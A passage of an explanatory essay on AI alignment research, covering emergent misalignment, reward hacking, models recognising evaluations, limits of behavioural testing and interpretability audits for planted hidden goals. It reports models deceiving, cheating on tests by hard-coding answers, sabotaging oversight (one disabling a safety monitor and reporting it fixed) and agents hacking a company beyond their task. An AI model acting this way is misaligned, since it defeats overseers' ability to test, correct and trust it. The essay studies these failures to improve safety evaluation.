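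The researchers then used an interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, patterns that can be more or less active. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 that looked most interesting, and strengthened each one to see what the model would do. Ten had a strong influence on misalignment. The most powerful was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

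The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and had no text by a bad character to copy. Some of these models wrote in their reasoning that they were taking on a "bad boy persona".

The damage was surprisingly easy to undo. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, even though the subject was unrelated to code. Afterward, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. One would expect this difference if the original fine-tuning had changed both the model's character and its habit of writing insecure code.

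Later work makes this repair look less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate recovery in its own experiments, but found that much of it was due to differences in answer length. Once length was corrected for, a model could be made misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and the instruction used by Tan and colleagues. With all three, a model could pass the standard questions but still become broadly misaligned in response to hard-to-predict triggers in the conversation.

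### Learning to cheat

Developers would not deliberately train a product on insecure code, but they do reward models for passing tests, and a model may learn to pass them by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. A November 2025 study by Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other ways. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions like those of Tan and colleagues reduced this spread by 75 to 90%.

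Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect at OpenAI. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, so a developer who used only that test would have seen no change. But the models deceived people more, made up more facts and were more likely to sabotage oversight. Their toxic persona feature also became more active.

### How general the effect is

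Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they had trusted. In the completion from the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the insecure-code version's completion, the speaker went after the person with a gun.

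GPT-4o became misaligned again. The researchers trained each of the 12 open models twice, and only two became misaligned both times, while three more did so once. The two consistent cases each had more than 200 billion weights. Smaller models can also be affected, since Betley and colleagues cite other work in which bad medical, financial and sporting advice affected models with as few as half a billion weights. The results suggest that insecure code is a fairly weak trigger and that the effect grows with model size, so a favourable verdict on one model may not hold for a larger one.

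Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted, based on one mid-sized model, that early stopping would work, and the newer results are more encouraging. But a developer needs to know when to stop, and Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe point by comparing the twin models on a test for a fault they already knew about.

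Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) pose a more basic challenge to the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any fine-tuning, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 user requests was to the training examples. After fine-tuning, the closer requests drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Training data written as code produced, on average, less than half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice.

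When Li and colleagues told four models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, this link with distance disappeared on average. They conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the whole model to an evil persona. They are probably right that the switch is not complete, but the models varied widely around that average. One showed nearly the same link as after fine-tuning, and another showed a strong link in the opposite direction. The results are also consistent with a more modest version of the account, in which training strengthens a character most in situations that resemble the training examples.

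Other work from 2026 supports that version. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening a single feature. They searched a million web documents for the text behind the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such patterns form early in pretraining and still affect a model's behaviour after post-training.

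*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a rival explanation, that fine-tuning merely erodes a model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a model that had no post-training. Their test was rough, though, because the model answered every question with code, so they had to disguise the questions as part of a web application.

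*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

### One rule and many weights

If a loan officer removes the high-income line from the scorecard in the first section, the result changes only for high-income loans with exactly 11 points, which drop to 10 and pass. She can list these loans before she makes the change, and she can put the line back if she dislikes the result.

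The rules in a large rule-based program interact, so a small edit can cause a failure in an unexpected place. But an engineer can trace the failure step by step to the rule that caused it. Betley and colleagues' result surprised even researchers in the field, and people still disagree about its cause after more than a year of work.

A learned system's standards of good and bad seem to be spread over patterns that also affect many other things it does. The model has no line of code against recommending murder that training on insecure code could have deleted. Even the toxic persona feature, which researchers can turn up and down, changes a whole group of behaviours when turned up. Wang and colleagues found that turning it up led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, which a sarcasm feature produced instead. They also found that none of the fine-tuned models matched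 any single feature.

An edit that works in one model can also fail in another. After training on bad medical advice, Li and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the pattern they had linked to its misalignment lowered the rate to 1.3%. They then removed the pattern they had found in a copy of the same model trained on insecure code, and the rate rose to 15.3%. So people can find and use some structure in a learned system's values, but so far nobody can edit those values one at a time.

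A judgment that a model is beneficial may therefore no longer hold after further training, even on an unrelated subject. Companies routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes, and a developer may train on faulty data without noticing. Wang and colleagues found that causing mild misalignment took 75% bad examples with code but only 25% with health advice. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

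The same problem affects the judgement that a model is human-compatible. If a model's willingness to accept correction is one trait of its character, training unrelated to correction could weaken that willingness. In the off-switch game, by contrast, one can calculate in advance how a change in the robot's beliefs will affect its willingness to defer.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

If training on a narrow fault can change a model's character for the worse, training on a few good habits might improve it. That would be useful because nobody can write an example for every situation a model will meet. Developers already rely on something like this in character training, where they teach a model general traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness and hope it will act on them in new situations.

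The companies have not published their full methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built a public version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and one devoted to the flourishing of humanity. They had a larger model play each character and trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote about its character and held conversations with itself, and they trained it further on that text. The resulting characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters created by instructions alone, and the models did no worse on ordinary tests of ability.

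They tried this only on three small models, however. The method also gave the models a harmful character, since one of the 11 was a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Someone therefore still has to choose the right character before using character training to make it last.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that good conduct spreads. The OpenAI researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with invented conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to redirection. They compared this model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. On 53 tests built independently by others, the new model did better on 44, with statistically significant improvements on 30, and did significantly worse on three.

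In a stricter experiment, the special conversations were all about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things. For example, on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a large improvement but still a poor score. On the general test of misalignment, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

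Jagadeesh and colleagues also repeated a version of the harmful-training experiment, using inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Their model got worse, but less than the comparison model did. If this holds up, developers may be able to keep a favorable verdict valid for longer by giving a model a character that later training does not easily change. The researchers say they can't yet tell what causes the resistance, and the company that ran the study sells the models.

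Other findings suggest that a model's good traits are only loosely connected. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models across many alignment tests, a model that did well on one test was only slightly more likely to do well on another, with an average correlation of about 0.11. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests this may be because post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, along with values that nobody intended. A model can also drift away from its assistant character during a single conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes Llama 3.3 70B doing this while talking to a simulated user in distress.

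Recent models score higher on average across the traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues measured, but corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, remains one of the weaker ones. It is also the trait that matters most for calling a model human-compatible, so a rising average could make a model look closer to Russell's idea than it is.

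## What tests of behaviour can and cannot show about a model's values

Corrigibility tests measure how a model responds when somebody tries to correct it. A model that accepts correction will score well, but so will one that accepts it only when it can tell it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that under certain conditions testers cannot tell two such models apart, however many tests they run.

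### A theorem about tests

The proof uses three terms. An evaluation regime is a testing procedure together with the finite set of conversations that can occur under it. Evaluation awareness means that a model's behaviour depends on something that differs between tests and real use, such as the wording of the instructions. The cause may be deception, or the model may only have learned to rely on a feature that test questions happen to share. The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis about the model that predicts the same test results as the true one.

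Santos-Grueiro's Theorem 1 has three assumptions:

1. Testers see only what the model does, and only in a finite set of conversations.
2. Models are flexible enough to act on signs that they are in a test.
3. Two different hypotheses about the model agree on everything it would do in the tests but disagree about what it would do elsewhere.

If all three are true, no test of behaviour under that regime can show which hypothesis is right. The probability of any test conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages. The testers choose their messages by the same procedure whichever hypothesis is true, and by the third assumption the model's replies have the same probabilities under both. Every conversation, and so every possible set of results, is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses.

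The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Platzer's rain detector and night detector already satisfy it on the original photographs, without being able to recognise a test. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes the usual remedy, a bigger sample, ineffective. If testers drew their cases at random from real use, and the model behaved the same way in tests as in use, 300 passes in a row would give them 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. But if the model behaves differently in tests, the results are no longer a sample of its behaviour in real use, and running another million tests of the same kind will not help.

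Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without falling into lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. In the tests, the two agents failed in 0.009% and 0.008% of runs. In real use, the first failed in 0.024% and the second in 48.4%. A single test without guardrails would almost certainly have exposed the second agent, but the testers would have had to realise that guardrails mattered.

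Santos-Grueiro easily produced a small language model whose behaviour depended on whether its instructions mentioned an evaluation. He offers this as an answer to the common objection that training favours simple solutions, and that "behave well" is simpler than "behave well when there are signs of a test". His result shows that such models are possible, but he produced one deliberately, so it is little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce one by accident.

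### What twenty passes are worth

Santos-Grueiro counts a hypothesis as verified only if no rival predicts the same results, but people usually accept a weaker standard. A regulator, for example, may be satisfied if the chance that a model is dangerous is small enough, and tests can reduce that chance without bringing it to zero.

As an invented example, suppose a tester thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a model is sound and a 0.1 probability that it misbehaves, but only when it sees no sign of a test. A sound model passes every test. An unsound one passes every test it recognises and misbehaves in half of the others. If it recognises 80% of tests, it fails one in ten, and its chance of passing twenty in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. After twenty passes, the probability that the model is unsound is

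0.1 × 0.12 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12) ≈ 0.013.

The same calculation for other rates of recognition gives:

| Share of tests the unsound model recognises | Probability that the model is unsound after 20 passes | Passes needed to get below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.0000001 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.013 | 23 |
| 99% | 0.091 | 479 |
| All | 0.1 | no number is enough |

The theorem describes the bottom row. In the other rows, tests still provide evidence, but halving the share of tests that the model fails to recognise roughly doubles the number needed. If a model goes from recognising 80% of tests to recognising 99%, the unrecognised share falls from 20% to 1%, so testers need about twenty times as many tests, even though the model may look much the same to them.

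The table also assumes that each test is an independent chance to detect the problem. Suppose instead that all twenty are variations on one scenario, and that the model has an 80% chance of recognising all of them and a 20% chance of recognising none. Twenty passes then reduce the 0.1 only to about 0.08. Testers therefore learn more from twenty unrelated scenarios than from a thousand versions of the same one.

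### How often models recognise tests

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can count how often it mentions a possible test. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found an increase from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results come from different tests, so they do not show whether one company's models suspect a test more often than the other's.

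A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's system card for that model, which reports fewer such remarks than for Opus 4.5. Anthropic took little comfort from this, because other analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

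Later system cards do not settle the matter. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused more often and worded its refusals differently. Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal activity that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.8 remarked on tests more than Mythos Preview did, although one automated measure pointed the other way. Anthropic describes the rate for Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than for earlier models. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's awareness of tests significant and "not always verbalized".

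Li and colleagues, who include two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to find the upper limit by asking models directly. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and long programming sessions. After each transcript, they asked a model questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. The most effective questions varied by model, so they searched for the best set of up to five for each one.

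They scored 12 models by AUC, the same measure as in the credit benchmark: here, how often a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best:

| Company | Scores, from older to newer models |
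|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

A model with a score of 0.89 can recognise any share of tests, not just 89%, if it mistakes enough real use for tests. If its ratings of tests and of real conversations form bell curves of equal width, it could recognise 80% of tests while mistaking about 19% of real conversations for tests. To recognise 99% of tests, it would have to mistake about 72% of real conversations. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, models labelled about half of real programming sessions as tests. An unsound model that recognised 99% of tests would pass nearly all of them, but it would also behave well in most real use, because it would mistake most real use for tests. However, it might misbehave in the few cases it rated as almost certainly real, and some of those might be important.

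The scores could overstate or understate models' awareness of being tested. A model that can spot a test when asked may never wonder about it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit. But a model might also hide what it knows, and nobody has found a good way to check for this. The real conversations used in the study came from public sources and probably differ from what any one company's models see every day.

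Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise tests, while Santos-Grueiro's theorem requires that models act on that recognition. A model may notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, or even behave worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation can do any harm. The figures therefore show that current models have much of the ability the theorem assumes, and that newer models have more of it, but not how often models use it.

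### Making tests more realistic

Testers can try to remove the clues. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here I is the information, in nats, that everything the model sees gives it about whether it is in a test (a coin toss carries about 0.69 nats). V is the largest difference, between tests and real use, in the probability of any action or set of actions. If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1, so an action that the model never takes in tests could make up at most 10% of its actions in real use. If the model can always tell whether it is in a test, the formula allows any value of V from 0 to 1.

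The limit applies whatever the model's aims are, so testers can benefit from disguising their tests better without knowing those aims. But 10% would be far too high for a disastrous action, and getting V below one in a thousand would require tests that leak less than a millionth of a nat. Nobody knows how to measure the leak that precisely, because it depends on clues that people may not have noticed.

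To make tests more realistic, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried this, and also tried replacing up to the last nine messages. The models' guesses about whether a conversation was a test still depended on which company's model had written the original. Every model judged real transcripts of Claude to be less like tests than those of GPT or Gemini. Testers would therefore do better to use conversations with an earlier model from the same family as the one being tested. The company that made the model has such conversations, but an outside institute may not.

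Realistic tests are well worth having, because a pass is much stronger evidence about a model's values when the model recognises 80% of tests as tests rather than 99%. But a disguise that works on one model may fail on the next, and models' rising scores at recognising tests suggest that testers will have to keep improving their disguises to stop the recognition rate from climbing.

### Trusting someone nobody has tested

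Scientists in every field draw conclusions about cases that nobody has observed. Engineers trust a bridge in winds it has not yet been exposed to, and philosophers have long known that several theories can fit any finite set of observations. Santos-Grueiro accepts this. He objects to treating a pass in one regime as proof of good behaviour everywhere, but he does not claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour is a sign of deception.

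The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that he is confident his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. He also points to the moon landing, where engineers got something very complicated right the first time it mattered. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he adds that image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use outside their training data, even though they make mistakes that no person would make.

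A model might try to mislead the people testing it. Carlsmith notes that very few sciences have to allow for this possibility in the things they study. A bridge, for example, does not behave better when an inspector is watching. A friend could mislead too, but people know a great deal about friends that does not come from testing them. They know how people generally feel about killing, and they have some idea from their own minds of what it is like to be fond of someone.

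In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that people should expect no more of a generally intelligent machine than they do of well-behaved people and trained animals. He calls an agent boundedly aligned if almost everyone it affects would find its behaviour acceptable almost all the time. The name alludes to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and knowledge look for decisions that are good enough.

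Minai thinks perfect alignment is impossible because a machine needs some dangerous abilities to be useful. A robot attendant in a nursing home has to cope with unexpected events, so it needs initiative, imagination and the ability to change its plans. An attendant that asked permission for every step would be worse than useless. But the same abilities would let it deceive and disobey people.

This is a sensible standard for "beneficial", since we don't demand proof before hiring a nurse. It is less helpful for deciding whether a machine meets it, for reasons Minai himself gives. People can see why a bird flies off or a bee stings partly because they share animals' biology and many of their drives. He expects advanced machines to be much harder to understand than any animal. He also warns that factory tests cannot guarantee the later behaviour of machines that keep learning.

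Even a model that almost always behaves well will fail often if it has enough users. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week with a chatbot and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, there will be 5,000 bad conversations a week. A nurse with the same failure rate would probably retire without having had a bad conversation. Because every copy of a model has the same weights, a situation that brings out a fault in one copy will tend to bring it out in all of them.

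### When a test cannot reproduce the stakes

Carlsmith's main concern is that nobody can safely test whether a model would permanently take power from people if it could. If it did, nobody could correct the mistake and try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The country with the mock dictator had the same problem, since it could not learn how he would use an army without giving him one.

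Many people doubt that any AI system will ever be in that position. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith asked his audience to separate that doubt from the question of whether such a system would be motivated to use its power. Someone can think the danger is far-fetched and still agree that, if it arose, relying on the system's good motives would be frightening.

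Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. A model needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. Testers can also study a model far more thoroughly than anyone can study a person. They can run it through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each round of training, with other AI systems doing much of the work. Carlsmith thinks people might fairly soon have better grounds for trusting a model of roughly human ability to refuse an option to take over the world than for trusting a human to refuse it. But he adds that being more trustworthy than a human is not the standard that matters in the end, since few people would want to give anyone that option.

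To justify trust, Carlsmith would want four things:

- The model follows instructions in situations that are safe to test, and people can tell accurately whether it does.
- It is not faking this good behaviour.
- Its good behaviour carries over to the dangerous situations.
- The instructions themselves rule out seizing power.

He considers the second the hardest, because a model with bad aims would try to behave exactly like a model with good ones. If people could rule out faking, the third would become a more ordinary scientific problem of studying how behaviour changes when a model moves from one kind of safe situation to another.

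This is a better guide to what testers should look for than the theorem alone. Tests of behaviour can help a lot with the first item and somewhat with the third, but they help very little with the second when a model recognises nearly every test. The second then requires another kind of evidence, perhaps from the model's internal activity. Carlsmith also expects that fewer tests will be safe to run as models become more capable. For example, a model that is good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run at all on computers with ordinary security. Success with one model would still be some evidence that the methods work, and that model might help to test its successor.

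### Is alignment the right thing to test for?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that better tests would not be enough. He claims that alignment has no good definition, that nobody can guarantee it where it is defined, and that achieving it would still not make society safe.

For the first claim, Großmann imagines that in 2000 an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, the invention would have been what its users wanted. If transformers later did great harm, people might call the system misaligned, although its behaviour had not changed. Großmann concludes that people must fix the target in advance, much as a court judges negligence by what someone could have known at the time. Fixing the target raises the same difficulties as Russell's "our objectives", which conflict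 and change. AI systems may themselves change these objectives, for instance by gradually making people more willing to let machines act on their own.

Some judgements of alignment are still meaningful despite these difficulties. Doctors disagree about exactly what health is, but they can tell that a patient with pneumonia is not healthy. Similarly, people can decide in advance that a model should not delete files without permission, then check whether it does. Großmann accepts that narrow targets like this are possible. The first claim is therefore a good objection only to sweeping verdicts.

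For the second claim, he cites results in computer science. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. For programs in general, no method can decide every such question. Monitoring a model in use has similar limits, since researchers have constructed models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. He also cites an experiment in which models trained on texts describing safety tests refused harmful requests more often on such tests, which suggests knowing about tests can inflate a model's score.

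Some harmful abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. In Großmann's example, a model writing a secure chat program avoids one function in a popular library because it has detected a previously unknown flaw in it. The model does not attack anyone, but its odd workaround may show an attacker where to look for the flaw.

Großmann acknowledges that the results about checking concern the worst case. They also apply to ordinary software, and engineers deal with them by writing programs that are easy to check. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal is roughly an attempt to do the same for AI. "Not solvable" here means that nobody can give a guarantee covering all the conditions a general system might meet. That seems correct, but nobody can give such a guarantee for a new drug either. Großmann's more worrying point is that rare failures add up at scale, as in the comparison between the chatbot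 and the nurse.

Großmann's third claim matters most for judging whether a system is beneficial. He argues that many institutions are protected by the effort it takes to file a comment or an application, and that AI can remove this protection without breaking any rule. Suppose a town's planning office can read 200 objections a month. A chatbot helps each resident write a clear, honest objection in five minutes, and the office receives 5,000. The office can no longer do its job, even though every resident got the help they wanted and no test of a single conversation would find anything wrong.

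Predictive policing, in which software decides where to send officers, can go wrong in a related way. Officers record more crime where they are sent, and the software learns from those records and sends still more officers there. A 2018 study that Großmann cites showed that this cycle can escalate unchecked even if officers accurately record the crime in each place they visit.

Groups of AI agents can also behave differently from their members. In one experiment, researchers built simulated organisations from models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles. The organisations were better than single models at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Nobody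 had established that the individual agents in either case were well aligned, so neither case shows that well-aligned agents become a badly behaved group. Großmann admits this about the simulated organisations.

Whether a model is beneficial depends partly on the society that uses it. The planning office might cope if it had software to group similar objections, and then the same chatbot with the same weights would do more good than harm. Tests of individual models are still useful, but a developer that has tested only its model cannot know whether it will benefit people once millions use it. Großmann would add continuous monitoring of social effects, institutions that can adapt quickly, and clear responsibility for whoever deploys an agent. People can start on these measures now, and they would still be useful if somebody found a perfect test of a model's values.

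## Looking inside: the 2025 audit of a model with a planted goal

A model that recognises tests can pass them while pursuing some other goal, so testers would also like evidence from inside the network. The opacity objection is that they can't get this evidence because nobody can read a network. If that is true, people can't tell what the model pursues and have little basis for calling it beneficial or human-compatible.

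*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a network like the one in the loan example is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but nobody can explain how the parts of its formula work together. Opacity here means this lack of an explanation, not secrecy. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), students in a first course often write parts of the training procedure themselves, and only the finished network is "fundamentally unsurveyable".

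It matters whether this opacity is permanent or only reflects what people don't yet know. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Some systems are opaque because they have too many weights for anyone to work through, though people could understand them in principle. Others are opaque because no human is in a position to understand them. According to the paper, core aspects of nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

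However, researchers can still learn a lot about a system that is opaque in principle. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque if nobody can know *all* the factors relevant to its behaviour. An auditor rarely needs to know all of them, just as a doctor can see that a bone is broken without following every molecule in the patient. Researchers can find out by trying whether they can answer a narrow question about a network, such as whether it has a secret goal.

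### Four teams and a secret goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes, the researchers trained the model to believe that reward models, the networks that score answers in RLHF, have biases such as preferring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to satisfy those biases and hide that it was doing so from users.

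The planted goal is an extreme form of the problem with ratings, because the model acts to raise its score rather than to help the user. The goal is also hard to spot from one conversation, since someone who asks for a banana bread recipe and gets one with chocolate chips has no reason to complain.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted goal. This is direct evidence against the strongest version of the opacity objection, though it comes from only one model and four teams.

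Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to get information from a model that has been trained to withhold it. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation, but an auditor can make it write the user's next message instead. That message may contain information the model has been trained to leave out of its answers as the assistant. This method requires control over the format of the conversation, but no understanding of the network.

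### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, a layer of a large language model produces a list of thousands of numbers. As in the networks that Smolensky described, concepts correspond to overlapping patterns across many of these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate these patterns. Researchers typically use it as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the lists of numbers.
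2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list by adding together patterns from a dictionary, which it learns at the same time.
3. They collect the passages where one pattern, now called a feature, is strongest. A person or another model reads these passages and gives the feature a label.
4. They strengthen or remove the feature while the language model is running and check whether its behaviour changes.

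In a common version, the training in step 2 minimises

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

Here h is the original list, dᵢ is a pattern in the dictionary, and aᵢ, which is never negative, is how strongly the autoencoder uses that pattern. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt list. The second term penalizes every pattern used, so the autoencoder learns to be sparse, meaning it uses only a few patterns at a time.

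For example, suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild h exactly from 3 of the first pattern and 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or from 5 of the third pattern alone. Training favours using the third pattern because the total strength is lower. If that pattern is strongest in recipes, the researchers might label it "recipes".

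That label is a guess until somebody carries out step 4. The "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o passed this test, since strengthening it made the model misbehave. But training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and most of its features are unrelated to what an auditor is looking for.

### Audits by machines

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could play it repeatedly. An agent working alone found the planted goal 13% of the time, and often got stuck on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the goal. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended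 bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate their ability.

*AuditBench* covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, with no penalty for wrong ones, so the results don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

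The agent could always chat with the model. The researchers gave it different additional tools:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words that the model must continue in its answer | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

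Three of the tools used varied texts, prompts and opening words written by a helper model, and none of the three looks inside the network. The honesty adjustment does, but it often made models claim faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they sometimes helped. Some models had learned to criticise proposed laws on AI. For one of them, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting, but in eight of 16 when it could see the autoencoder's features. It asked about AI policy because it saw features about regulation and criticism of governments. With each of three other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times.

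In another case, the autoencoder pointed to programming contest formats. The model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, but the agent didn't work out what the evidence meant and asked only general questions about coding.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability was key, but the two studies used different models and tools, and *AuditBench* did not let its agent search the training data. Models were also much easier to audit when they had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned it from sample conversations. Across all tools, the average success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, so a tool that works well on one model may do badly on another.

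*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the sabotaging models switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported the problem fixed.

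An automated agent tested all five models. A researcher who didn't know which were which had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the clear evidence against the other two was hard to find among about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious ones himself. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide from an audit, so the test shows only that the method can catch a fairly careless one.

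### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another way to look inside a model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns the activity in a layer into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, now or later, whether or not the model ends up saying them.

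To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activity affects the final layer at the same token and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one grid of numbers, J, for each layer. For any activity h, the lens calculates

softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the model's own table for turning final activity into word scores, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the activity generally makes the model likely to say, whatever the current conversation is about.

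A word in this list might accompany the model's reasoning without affecting it, so Gurnee and colleagues tested for cause and effect. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

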